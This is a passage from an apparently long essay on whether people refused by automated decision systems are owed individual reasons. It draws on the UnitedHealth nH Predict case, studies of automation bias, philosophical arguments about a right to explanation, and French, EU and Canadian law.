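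UnitedHealth disputes the central claim. It has said since 2023 that nH Predict helps staff plan care and does not decide coverage, and in a 2024 court filing it denied using the tool. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Amend Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2025) records that in August 2025 UnitedHealth asked the court to consider first whether it had used nH Predict "in place of physician medical directors" when it refused the named patients' care. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) has a section on how care coordinators used the tool. The dispute therefore seems to be more about how far nH Predict influenced refusals than about whether staff used it.

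That could be hard to tell from the signatures on the denials. Potter reports that UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, which built the tool, set a target in 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days. If so, an employee who sided with a patient's doctor against the tool's estimate would have made the target harder to meet.

No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the judge had to assume they were true to decide which claims could continue. The court dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It let the patients continue to argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts and its duty of good faith, because the contracts promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The patients had not completed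 all four levels of appeal, but the court excused them because, if the allegations were true, finishing would have been virtually impossible.

In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents, granting all or part of the plaintiffs' requests in six of seven categories (Becker's Payer Issues, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). By August the two sides were arguing over whether the company could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). When Potter wrote in late September, the court had not decided whether the case could proceed on behalf of all affected patients. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's earlier *Scheduling Order* (2025) gave the parties until April 2027 to question trial experts.

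### What a reversal rate shows

Potter notes that people have quoted the alleged 90% reversal rate as nH Predict's error rate. But almost nobody appealed, and the people who did may have been unusual. Suppose an insurer denies 10,000 claims, 20 patients appeal, and 18 of them win. If every appeal is decided correctly, all of the following are possible.

| Who appeals | Wrong denials | Appeals from these | Right denials | Appeals from these | Share of appeals that succeed | True error rate |
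|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with strong cases | 500 | 18 | 9,500 | 2 | 90% | 5% |
| A typical mix of people | 9,000 | 18 | 1,000 | 2 | 90% | 90% |
| Fewer of the wrongly denied, perhaps because they are too ill | 9,500 | 18 | 500 | 2 | 90% | 95% |

The appeals prove only that at least 18 of the 10,000 denials were wrong and at least 2 were right. The general formula is

share of appeals that succeed = e·w / (e·w + (1 − e)·r)

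Here e is the true error rate, w is the share of wrongly denied patients who appeal, and r is the share of rightly denied patients who appeal. The reversal rate equals the error rate only if w and r are the same. In the first row of the table, w is 3.6% and r is about 0.02%.

A reversal doesn't always mean the original decision was a mistake. A patient may have sent a medical record the health insurer had never seen, or the insurer may have decided that paying was cheaper than contesting the appeal.

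Appeal results are more informative when more people appeal. According to figures Potter cites, Medicare Advantage insurers refused a total of 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of these refusals, and over 80% of the appeals succeeded, so insurers reversed at least 9.6% of all their refusals, or more than 300,000. Nobody knows how many of the roughly 2.8 million refusals that patients didn't appeal would also have been reversed.

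A high reversal rate still gives an insurer a strong reason to check whether the denials that nobody appealed were correct. It could ask independent doctors to review a few hundred of them, picked at random. An insurer that knows it loses nine appeals in ten and never does this can't reasonably cite the small number of appeals as evidence that its decisions are sound.

### Whether reviewers correct the model

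Idaho once had a step called reconsideration, in which a person reviewed the budget the software had calculated. According to the 2016 ruling, 62% of budgets went up afterwards. The state later abolished the step. The 62% shows that human reviewers can depart from a computer's figure very often, although, as with nH Predict, it isn't an error rate for the software. These reviewers could get a budget changed, unlike the hearing officers in Idaho's later appeals.

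People defer much more in some experiments. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. With no recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the recommendations favoured one racial group, participants favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases. They could see the candidates' CVs but had no particular reason to doubt the recommendations.

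Expertise reduces the influence of wrong AI suggestions but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists also did much worse when it was wrong, rating fewer than half of those scans correctly. All of them could see the scans, so access to the evidence did not protect them from bad suggestions.

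A field experiment in Wisconsin tested whether a risk score from a tool other than COMPAS improved a judge's bail decisions. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the score. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) report in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* that the tool's recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions. This is a reason not to assume that a person and a model will correct each other's mistakes, though it doesn't show that the judge deferred to the tool.

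The most encouraging field evidence comes from a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a software fault made the system show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The staff did not know about the fault, but they had information from the caller and could look up the family's records.

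*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, found a pattern in 106 experiments that fits this result. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination tended to do better when the people were more accurate than the AI on their own. A reviewer is more likely to be more accurate than the AI if, like the hotline staff, she has relevant information that the model lacked.

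None of these studies is about appeals, where the reviewer also knows that the organisation has already refused the person and may be reluctant to contradict a colleague. But in an appeal, unlike a routine check, the person can supply the missing fact. Whether she can depends on what she has been able to find out. In Stewart's survey of legal cases, people won 101 of the 109 resolved cases in which they had obtained evidence about the system, and 1 of the 11 in which they had not, although people with stronger cases may also have been more likely to obtain evidence.

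## Whether a general justification can be enough

Knowing the facts behind a decision may help a person overturn it, but that does not prove that the deployer has a duty to provide them. Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about whether the deployer has this duty. Some think it has done enough if it can show that its system is accurate, lawful and fair overall. Others think it also owes each person an explanation of the decision in their own case.

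### Reasons are always partly general

In *Giving Reasons* (1995), the legal theorist Frederick Schauer described a basic difficulty with reasons, which is that they always cover more cases than the one they explain. A reason that could apply to only one person would hardly be a reason. If a bank refuses a loan "because your file records three late payments", its reason applies to everyone with three late payments on file. If it then lends to another such applicant, it will have to explain how that applicant was different.

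Nobody can therefore demand a purely individual reason, but an organisation can still explain a particular decision by combining a rule, such as "at an income of €30,000, three late payments bring the estimate below 0.70", with a claim about the person, such as "your file records three". In the loan example, the mistake is in the record behind the claim about the person, and a general explanation leaves that claim out.

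Schauer's point also shows why reasons are worth having. When the bank gives a reason for refusing a loan, it commits itself to treating similar people alike, so the applicant can object if it lent to somebody with the same record. Schauer recognised that this commitment burdens decision-makers, and the law sometimes lets them avoid it. Juries, for example, usually give verdicts without reasons.

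### The comparison with human decision-makers

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues (2019) worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because these critics overestimate how transparent people are. They review evidence that human decisions are often opaque too, and argue that AI is in some respects little worse than people, or even better.

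Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces this argument to two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent. Hill rejects the argument, and the second premise looks weak. If bank managers had never given honest reasons for refusing loans, that would be a reason to expect more transparency from them rather than to accept as little from AI.

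A bank can also rerun its model on a loan application in seconds, with one late payment instead of three, whereas a loan officer can't forget the original application and decide it again. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that some situations call for a higher standard of transparency from algorithms than from people.

The comparison with people is most persuasive against a demand to explain every calculation inside a model, as Olsen and colleagues' argument about caseworkers suggests. The applicant in the loan example only wants to know how many late payments the bank counted and whether one would have changed the result. She could reasonably ask a human banker the same questions.

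### Accuracy and fair procedure

Others argue that explanations are unnecessary if a system is accurate enough. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) connects this view to what the philosopher John Rawls called imperfect procedural justice. On Buijsman's reading, a procedure is just if it leads to the right result often enough, and an individual decision is justified if it came from consistently applying a just procedure. The usual example is a criminal trial, which can be a just procedure even though courts sometimes convict innocent people.

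The view that a general justification can be enough is somewhat convincing in medicine. Alex London, a philosopher whose work Buijsman discusses, points out that doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work. If a hospital chose a less accurate system because it was easier to explain, it would fail to diagnose some patients' diseases.

A trial is a good procedure partly because the accused can see the evidence, answer it and appeal. A bank that leaves out these steps can't use a comparison with a trial to excuse a mistaken refusal as an unavoidable error of a good procedure.

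Buijsman's main objection is that an accurate model doesn't guarantee accurate decisions once people are involved. In one experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time without AI and 53.9% with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time, because they usually ignored the advice when they disagreed with it. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters put in less effort and did worse with an 85% accurate system than with a 75% accurate one.

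These experiments don't show that explanations would have helped. Buijsman accepts that current explanations of AI are often inadequate, and suggests designing the process so that a person can explain the final decision without referring to the opaque model. A loan officer would then have to assess the application herself, which takes more work than checking the model's output. She might still believe the false record, but she could tell the applicant that she had relied on it.

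### Doubts about a right to explanation

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, accepts that explanations of automated decisions would do people good. They would help people judge whether a decision was fair, plan what to do next and notice wider social harm. But a right also imposes a burden, and Taylor identifies three obstacles to justifying it:

- With an opaque system, it may be impossible to find out which facts made a difference.
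- People often want to know why a fact counted, and software has no motives to report. A mortgage applicant might learn that her short loan history counted against her. The bank might use loan history as a sign of how people handle credit, or it might count only because people with long histories tend to be richer, which seems less fair.
- Organisations would have to accept far more scrutiny than anyone ever applied to bank managers.

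Taylor suggests judging automated systems by their outcomes instead. If a lender's model consistently favours the rich, people can object without knowing the reasons for its decisions. Taylor admits that it is unclear how well this would protect fairness and autonomy.

The first two obstacles are smaller in the loan example. The bank can rerun the application to find out whether the number of late payments made a difference. People at the bank also chose what the model should predict and which facts it could use, and they can explain those choices even if the software can't. Taylor accepts that a system might have reasons "by proxy" in this sense, but notes that companies often hide them. Companies choose to hide these reasons, so their secrecy doesn't make a right to explanation impossible.

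Explaining individual decisions is a burden, but American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since 1976. The law demands less than a full explanation of each decision, however. Judging a bank by its overall outcomes would not help an applicant refused by mistake, because one mistaken refusal wouldn't show up in the bank's statistics.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, go further than Taylor and argue that in most cases a right to an explanation would be unnecessary, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get what its supporters want. Their argument applies to explanations of whole systems as well as single decisions, so it doesn't support a deployer that offers a general explanation instead of a reason for an individual decision. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that an individual decision was unjustified, but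 they consider such cases too rare and scattered to justify a right.

The loan refusal could be one of these cases, so it matters how rare they are. The FTC found that 5% of consumers had credit-report errors that could cost them money, which would be a lot of people if an explanation were the only way to find the errors.

Karlan and Kugelberg could reply that the bank can find the two false entries without explaining anything. Before it decides, it could show every applicant her recorded payments and ask whether they are right, much as Huang and Grote suggest. This is probably the best answer to the loan example, but it works only if the applicant can check all the facts that matter. If the bank uses several hundred facts, she needs some explanation to know which ones to concentrate on.

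Cordasco and Véliz (2026) object to basing a right to explanation on people's interest in standing up for themselves. To serve that interest, an explanation has to be true and open to independent checking. They argue that meeting both conditions makes decisions worse when the decision-maker can't state the criteria in advance. For example, a publisher choosing first novels might miss an original book if she had to stick to a checklist. They conclude that this interest isn't enough by itself to justify a general right, though legality, fairness and trust can justify detailed explanations in some cases.

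A loan decision is less open-ended because the bank has already decided what to predict and how high the estimate must be. Telling the applicant what is in her file would not make the bank's model less accurate.

### What deployers owe to people

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) makes the best-known philosophical case for this right. It begins with Josef K. in Franz Kafka's *The Trial*, who can't defend himself because nobody tells him what he is accused of. Vredenburgh argues that K. lacks *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent his interests to the people in charge and pursue them under their rules. People need this ability to influence rules, plan their lives around them and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. It matters most in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid.

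Vredenburgh argues that organisations should explain the relevant rules in broad terms and say why these are appropriate, and that people should have access to free expert help. Giving everyone a detailed reason for every decision would cost too much, because organisations would have to collect extensive data about individuals and document every step. Vredenburgh allows for more personal explanations when more depends on the decision, as with loans in a society where poorer people need credit to get an education.

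An Australian case supports this modest version. A government system spread people's yearly income evenly over the year to identify those who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of seasonal work, then earned nothing for six months and claimed benefits. The system would assume she had earned A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including those when she had no work, and might send her a debt notice. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without a detailed explanation of their own notices.

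They could do this because the method was simple and they knew when they had worked. The loan applicant doesn't know how the model works or what is in her file, so a broad description of the rules wouldn't be enough for her. Giving her a reason would also take little effort, because the bank already has the data and can easily rerun the model. Vredenburgh's reasoning therefore seems to support explaining the individual decision on her loan, though not every individual decision.

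In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Behrends, Basl and Grant (2023) argue that decision-makers owe people proper consideration, both in assessing the evidence and in deciding how to act on it, and that automated systems sometimes violate this duty, for example by ignoring available evidence. On this view, a bank that ignores a letter from an applicant's lender wrongs her even if its refusal letter is clear. A reason specific to her case would help her tell whether the bank had considered her evidence.

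Katherine Strandburg, a legal scholar, emphasises what explanations do inside an organisation in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019). Strandburg treats an explanation mainly as a justification showing that a decision fits acceptable rules, rather than as a report of someone's thinking. In a large organisation, some people write the rules and many others apply them. Explanations let reviewers correct individual decisions and help the rule writers see which rules work badly.

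An official who has to write "we stopped your benefit because one signature was missing" 500 times may start to doubt the rule and tell whoever wrote it. If she sends 500 copies of a letter saying only that the recipient did not meet the conditions, she and her managers have less reason to notice the problem.

### When the rule is unjust

A reason for an individual decision is much less useful to someone who objects to the rule itself. In England's 2020 A-level grading, Ofqual could have told a student, "You ranked third in a class of 20, and the formula allowed two top grades." She could have confirmed this and still objected that her grade shouldn't depend on earlier students' results at her school.

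Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, uses this case to argue for what she calls *system-level justification*. She lists five things a government could justify:

1. the decision in one person's case;
2. the algorithm or decision rule;
3. the choice of what the system should optimise;
4. how, and how well, its builders trained it to do that;
5. its effects on different groups and on society.

Pamuk thinks that most work on explaining AI concentrates on the first two, and wants officials to defend the other three in public. Citizens could then judge the system by political standards of fairness, which may be stricter than the law. She argues that the A-level model was lawful, but that people objected because it favoured private schools over state schools. People could also work out who was responsible, because the government explained how its wish to limit grade inflation had shaped the model. The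 head of Ofqual and the most senior civil servant in the education department left their posts.

Individual explanations might have distracted people from the question of whether Ofqual's rules were justified. If Ofqual had told students how they could have got better grades, Pamuk suggests, good students at state schools would have concluded that they needed to work even harder. She makes a similar point about a US policy announced in March 2025, under which the State Department uses AI to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups and revokes visas. If the department told a student which phrase had led it to revoke her visa, other students would mainly learn what not to write, and the department still wouldn't have defended the policy. So an organisation can avoid justifying its rules by explaining individual decisions, as well as the other way round.

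Pamuk also objects that counterfactual explanations make people dependent on a system they can't question, because they have to follow its advice to get what they need. This is a good objection to using them for recourse, but it doesn't apply to "one late payment would have given 0.74", which the applicant can use as evidence against the bank without having to change anything.

A real system-level justification would require more than deployers usually offer. "Our model is accurate and we have tested it for bias" covers the fourth item and part of the fifth. Pamuk also wants officials to explain how they weigh one kind of mistake against another. In the loan example, the bank would have to defend setting its threshold by a 7 to 3 ratio between the cost of a bad loan and the cost of turning away a good customer, and say whether those figures include the cost to the customer. Pamuk is writing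 about governments, though, and a private bank doesn't answer to voters.

Some legal scholars think public bodies can satisfy the law with a general justification. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that American agencies can generally use machine learning if they explain what an algorithm is for and show that it works as intended. According to Pamuk, they hold that administrative law does not require an intuitive connection between the facts an algorithm uses and its decision. She accepts that they may be right about the law, but thinks democratic accountability requires more.

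American courts have also sometimes required more than a general description of the system, as in the Houston and Idaho cases.

*Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolářová and Schmude, 2026) argues that people want to know whether a decision was right as well as how a system produced it. It distinguishes local justifications, which concern one decision, from global ones, which concern the whole system. Its examples of what a deployer could publish concern software that Austria's employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' prospects. One example sets out arguments for and against the claim that a wrong rating could harm people. A jobseeker could use these arguments to decide whether she objected to the system, but not to find out whether her own rating was wrong.

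Kolářová and Schmude also expect people to accept unfavourable decisions more easily if they share the institution's aims. This is a benefit when the decision is right, but the danger is that people may also accept wrong decisions. The loan applicant may well agree that banks should lend only to people who are likely to repay, and so accept a refusal that the bank's own rule didn't justify.

### Errors in one case and errors across many

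Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 applicants a 0.66 probability of repaying a loan. It is right about 9,900 of them, but the other 100 have false late payments on file, and their true probability is 0.74. If the bank lent to everyone as a test, about 6,608 would repay, or 66.08%. An auditor who compared this with the model's estimate of 66% would find almost perfect accuracy. To find the 100 errors, someone would have to compare the files with outside records, and each of the 100 people is well placed to check her own.

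Other errors don't show up in any one person's case. Suppose the model underestimates people who have recently changed jobs. The bank lends to 200 of them whose estimated chance of repaying is 0.66. The model predicts that 132 will repay, but 156 (78%) do, so the bank should have been approving such applicants. None of the 200 could have shown this alone, because a single repayment is consistent with a prediction that about two-thirds of them would repay.

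| Error | Who can find it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| The file includes somebody else's late payments. | The applicant | The number on her file |
| She paid late only because her employer's payroll system failed. | The applicant | To know that late payments counted against her |
| The model underestimates people who recently changed jobs. | Somebody who can compare many estimates with results | Repayment records for many borrowers |
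| The bank rejects every appeal without reading it. | Somebody who can examine many appeals | The files and outcomes of those appeals |
| A grading formula holds back good students at some schools. | Anyone who understands the formula, though its full effect appears only across schools | The formula and the results for each school |

Reasons given to individuals can also help people find errors that appear only across many cases. Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and applied for a series of low-skill jobs that used personality tests. Every employer rejected him. After a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most people would not have known what to do with that information. Vredenburgh suggests that advocates whose help is free could collect the experiences of many people like Behm and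 look for patterns.

An advocate could do this much more easily if the rejection letters gave real reasons. If 200 people brought her letters saying that a personality test had ruled them out, she could ask how many of them had a mental illness and whether the test was relevant to the job. She would learn much less from 200 letters saying that the employer had chosen other candidates.

However, leaving this work entirely to the people affected would be unreasonable. Kolářová and Schmude argue that institutions should have the main responsibility for checking automated decisions, because individual challenges can't fix systemic problems. They compare relying on such challenges with relying on cookie banners, which give people a choice on every website and lead many of them to stop paying attention. A bank should therefore itself look for errors like the one about job changes.

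### Where the two demands conflict

"Why did you refuse me?" and "Why should you be allowed to decide this way?" are different questions, and much of the dispute comes from treating an answer to one as an answer to the other. The bank could give the applicant a specific reason for the refusal and also defend its model in public. Apart from the cost, doing one would not make the other harder.

Accuracy and individual explanation conflict if the deployer can explain individual decisions only by using a less accurate model. Suppose that a complex model makes 100 mistakes in every 1,000 decisions, while a simpler one makes 120 but lets the deployer give people reasons they can check. Suppose also that nobody can successfully challenge the complex model's mistakes, and that appeals never overturn a correct decision. The simpler model then leaves fewer mistakes if people get more than 20 of its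 120 corrected, or more than one in six.

Even somebody who cares only about outcomes therefore can't judge which model is better by accuracy alone. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability, so the loss of accuracy may also be small. In the loan example there is no loss, because the bank can rerun its existing model. For other decisions, which model is better depends on how many mistakes people would get corrected if they had the reasons, and a deployer that has only ever sent general explanations can't know how many that is.

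## Laws that require reasons for the individual case

The GDPR and the American rules on credit refusals require organisations, in some cases, to give people more than a general explanation. Other rules place similar duties on French public bodies, Canadian federal departments, American health insurers and online platforms in the EU, and a new Colorado law is due to add another in January 2027.

Even a law that covers many decisions is of little use if a general explanation satisfies it or if deployers can ignore it without consequence.

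| Law | What triggers the duty | What the deployer must tell the person | What can follow if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| French administrative code | A public body bases a decision about her at least partly on an algorithm | That it used one and, on request, her data and the weights applied to her | A fully automated decision without the notice is void |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on a high-risk AI system significantly affects her | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Complaint to a regulator; penalties depend on national law |
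| Canada's directive | A federal department uses software to make or support a decision about her | Anything from a web page to an explanation with each refusal, depending on the impact | Measures inside the government |
| US Medicare Advantage rules | An insurer refuses or ends care | Specific reasons, though sometimes only after she appeals | Reversal on appeal; action by the regulator |
| Colorado's 2026 law | A tool materially influences a decision that goes against her | The tool's role in the decision | Action by the attorney general |
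| EU Digital Services Act, Article 17 | A platform restricts her post or account | The facts it relied on and the rule she broke | Complaint, lawsuit or fine |

### What French agencies must disclose

France's first data protection law, from 1978, gave people a right to know and contest the data and reasoning behind automated results used against them. But according to *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025), this right had almost fallen out of use by about 1990, partly because of the data protection authority.

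A 2016 law tried again, for public bodies only. Lanna (2026), in *France*, counts four duties. Agencies must publish general information about their algorithms, tell a person when one contributed to a decision about her, give her details if she asks, and disclose the source code. The published information and the code are the same for everybody. The details on request can be much more specific, because the Journal officiel's *Décret n° 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017) entitles her to know:

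1. how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision;
2. which data it processed, and where they came from;
3. its parameters and, where applicable, their weights, as applied to her situation;
4. the operations it carried out.

If a French public lender used the two-fact model from the loan example, it would have to tell the applicant that her file records three late payments, which register supplied them, and that each one lowers the estimate by 0.04. She could then work out that one late payment would have given an estimate of 0.74, a figure that no European court clearly requires a bank to provide. She would also know where to send her correction.

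This duty covers decisions that rest only partly on an algorithm, so an agency can't escape it by adding an employee who clicks "confirm".

The Défenseur des droits (2025), France's official defender of citizens' rights, describes a case in which parents used personal data of this kind to find an error. In 2021 a system called Affelnet, which helps assign pupils to upper secondary schools, rejected all of a girl's choices. Her parents knew that her grades were good and asked to see the information behind the decision. Her record showed 0.000 points for school results, and the authority then corrected the error.

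A committee was supposed to help the regional director assign places, but the Défenseur des droits found no evidence that it had been involved in her case. An accurate description of how Affelnet awards points would not have revealed the zero. One complaint doesn't show how often such errors happen, but it does show that a person may need very little information to find one.

The list of four items works less well for machine learning. A neural network may have millions of weights, and sending them to someone would not explain anything. The legal scholar Winston Maxwell, whom the Défenseur des droits cites, doubts that an agency could determine exactly how much each feature counted, since the available methods only approximate this. The decree would be easier to apply to such models if it also let people ask what the result would have been with different facts.

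### Two rulings by France's constitutional court

In 2018 France's parliament allowed public bodies to fully automate many decisions about individuals. Opponents argued that an agency using a self-learning algorithm would not know the rules behind its own decisions. The Conseil constitutionnel (2018), France's constitutional court, upheld the law but interpreted it strictly. An agency must disclose that it used an algorithm and explain the algorithm's main features on request. Anyone who appeals is entitled to a review that does not rely on the algorithm alone. The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

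The French court concluded from the duty to disclose that an agency may not use an algorithm as the only basis for a decision if it can't explain how the algorithm works without revealing a legally protected secret. The Texas court suggested much the same approach for the Houston teachers. German courts, by contrast, have had to decide how much of SCHUFA's secret a person may see.

The agency must also control the algorithm well enough to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled the person's case. The court concluded that an agency cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval.

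This part of the ruling excludes less than some legislators wanted. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale gave deep learning as an example of a method that agencies would be unable to use for automatic decisions. But a model that an agency trains once, tests and then leaves unchanged does not revise its own rules, so it could comply with this part of the ruling. The agency would still have to explain the individual result.

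The Dutch childcare benefits model would have been harder to defend, because it recalculated its weights as staff added new examples. But the French ruling would not have prevented its use, because Dutch officials made the final decisions. The Défenseur des droits thinks the restriction could extend to partly automated decisions, since people can ask for the weights in those cases too, but the court has not said so.

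The Conseil constitutionnel's second ruling, *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020* (2020), concerned university admissions. Students apply through a national platform called Parcoursup, and each institution ranks its own applicants, sometimes with an algorithm. Parliament had exempted the institutions from the usual disclosure rules to keep their deliberations secret. A students' union argued that this left refused applicants without the means to challenge a decision.

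The court accepted the secrecy, partly because the law does not let an algorithm alone decide an application. It noted that a refused applicant can ask for the criteria used to assess her and the "pedagogical reasons" for the decision. The answer can include the weights of the general criteria. Other people have no such right, so the court required each institution to publish its criteria after the admissions round and to state how far it used an algorithm.

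Applicants therefore get individual reasons and the public gets a general explanation. This division is fairly sensible, but it assumes that a person formed reasons about each applicant. The Paris 1 law degree received 14,777 applications in 2018, and boards have about a month to review them. Reading them at five minutes each would take more than 1,200 hours, so the reasons given to many refused applicants probably come from the ranking formula.

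That would be acceptable if the letter accurately described the formula's effect. Sciences Po Bordeaux has looked partly at how far an applicant's grades exceed her class average. A student with 15 out of 20 in a class averaging 15 might read in her letter that her grades were too low, and wonder how somebody with 14 got in. She needs to know that the institution compared her with her classmates, and which class average it had on file.

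### When a French agency leaves out the notice

Since 1 July 2020, a fully automated decision has been void if it doesn't mention the algorithm, according to slides by Etalab (2020), the French government's data office. No text expressly extends this penalty to partly automated decisions. Ducros and colleagues trace this to 2018, when a Senate committee proposed to void any decision that lacked the notice, but the government moved the penalty into a provision that covers only full automation. If an employee clicks "confirm" on the algorithm's result, the agency must still mention the algorithm, but the decision may well remain valid if it doesn't.

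Ducros and colleagues collected 163 rulings from June 2022 to August 2024 in which someone relied on the 2016 rule. All but two concerned social benefits, mostly demands to repay money. Only one court annulled a decision because the notice was missing.

The claimants usually suspected that a risk score had selected them for a check. The courts replied that an officer had examined the file and made the decision, so it was not based on an algorithm. In five rulings, the courts faulted claimants for failing to prove that an agency had used an algorithm, even though the agency should have disclosed this in the missing notice. In the German cases against SCHUFA, the Federal Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem by presuming that the score had mattered. In another 37 rulings, French courts treated the notice as a formality that does not affect whether the decision is lawful.

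The distinction between selecting somebody for investigation and deciding her case has some basis. If an officer finds that a woman failed to declare her wages, the undeclared wages are the reason she owes money, and the risk score explains only why the officer investigated her. But if the score singles out disabled people or single parents, they have grounds for complaint even when the repayment demand is accurate. Ducros and colleagues suggest that claimants might do better to challenge the selection itself.

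In the table of cases, about two in five claimants won on a ground other than the rule about algorithms. Many of the decisions were therefore faulty, but the courts did not use that rule to find the fault. One lawyer represented the claimants in 90% of the cases, so the rulings show how courts respond to one person's line of argument and can't be used to estimate how often agencies omit the notice.

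The same university had also tested the right directly in 2023, by asking public and private organisations about 14 algorithms under several laws. Six gave a substantive answer, and five of those refused. The sixth, the employment agency Pôle emploi, sent the source code of a tool that prioritises jobseekers' emails. Fourteen requests are too few for a reliable success rate, but the only successful one produced a general explanation, because the code is the same for every jobseeker.

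An agency may have nobody responsible for answering requests. The Défenseur des droits found that the work could fall to a data protection officer, an officer for access to documents or a ministry's data administrator, often without a clear choice between them. A person who gets no reply about a document can go to the Cada, the commission on access to administrative documents, but it can only give an opinion. She has to go to court to force the agency to comply.

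### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions. Article 86 applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk systems include many used for hiring, exam grading, public benefits and credit scoring. The article can cover partly automated decisions, such as one made by a loan officer who considers a score among other things. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

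The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of two things: what part the AI system played in reaching the decision, and what the decision's main elements were. A bank could answer the part about the system's role with this sentence:

> Our system estimates the probability of repayment, and a trained loan officer considers the estimate together with the rest of the application.

That explanation is general, because the bank could send it to every applicant, including those it approved. It would still be useful to her, because she would learn that a model was involved and that a person supposedly made the final decision.

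Any reason specific to the individual case therefore has to come from the "main elements of the decision". The phrase could mean the recorded late payments and their effect, or only headings such as "creditworthiness" and "existing commitments". The Défenseur des droits points out that the Act doesn't define "meaningful" either. Courts may follow the CJEU, which read the same word in the GDPR as requiring an explanation that helps the person contest the decision. Until they do, a bank's letter can look complete even if it has three paragraphs about the system's role and one line about the applicant.

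The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act may not be in force. Like most of the Act, it was due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published in The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment does not appear to have changed the date for Article 86, since the Commission's proposal delayed parts of the Act's third chapter and Article 86 is in the ninth.

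But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the third chapter. An applicant refused a loan in autumn 2026 can argue that she already has a right to an explanation, and the bank can reply that no credit model legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. The applicant's reading fits the wording of Article 86 better, but her right depends on a definition that has been postponed, which makes it a weak basis for a lawsuit.

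The penalties for breaching Article 86 are also uncertain. The Act sets maximum fines for breaches of a list of duties, but Article 86 is not on the list, so member states have to make their own rules. People can complain to the authority that supervises the systems.

### Canada's scaled duties

Under Canada's 2019 *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the explanation a federal department must give depends on how serious the decision's effects could be. The directive covers software that departments use to make or support administrative decisions. Before using a system, the department completes a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four levels, ranging from brief, easily reversed effects to permanent ones.

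Under the original version, a department could explain the common results of a Level I system on an FAQ page on the web. At Level II, it had to give a meaningful explanation of any refusal on request. At Levels III and IV, it had to include one with every refusal. A later revision added more detail about what an explanation must contain, including the main factors behind the decision.

This is close to Vredenburgh's view that organisations should give more personal explanations when more depends on the decision. It also openly accepts general explanations for minor matters, which seems reasonable if a mistake delays somebody by a few days. But a level describes the system and doesn't reflect each person's circumstances. A short delay in a small payment may be trivial for most recipients but cause one of them to lose her flat, and she would get the same web page as the others.

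The department also rates its own system. It publishes the assessment, so outsiders can object to the rating, but they can't learn from it what refused applicants receive. The directive is an internal government policy, so a person can't enforce it as she could a statute. In practice she would ask the Federal Court to review whether the decision was reasonable.

The directive would not apply to Chinook as the immigration department describes it, even though the tool supplies the standard paragraphs that applicants struggle to dispute. A duty that depends on what the software does may not cover a problem caused by how officers write their decisions.

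### Individual circumstances in Medicare Advantage

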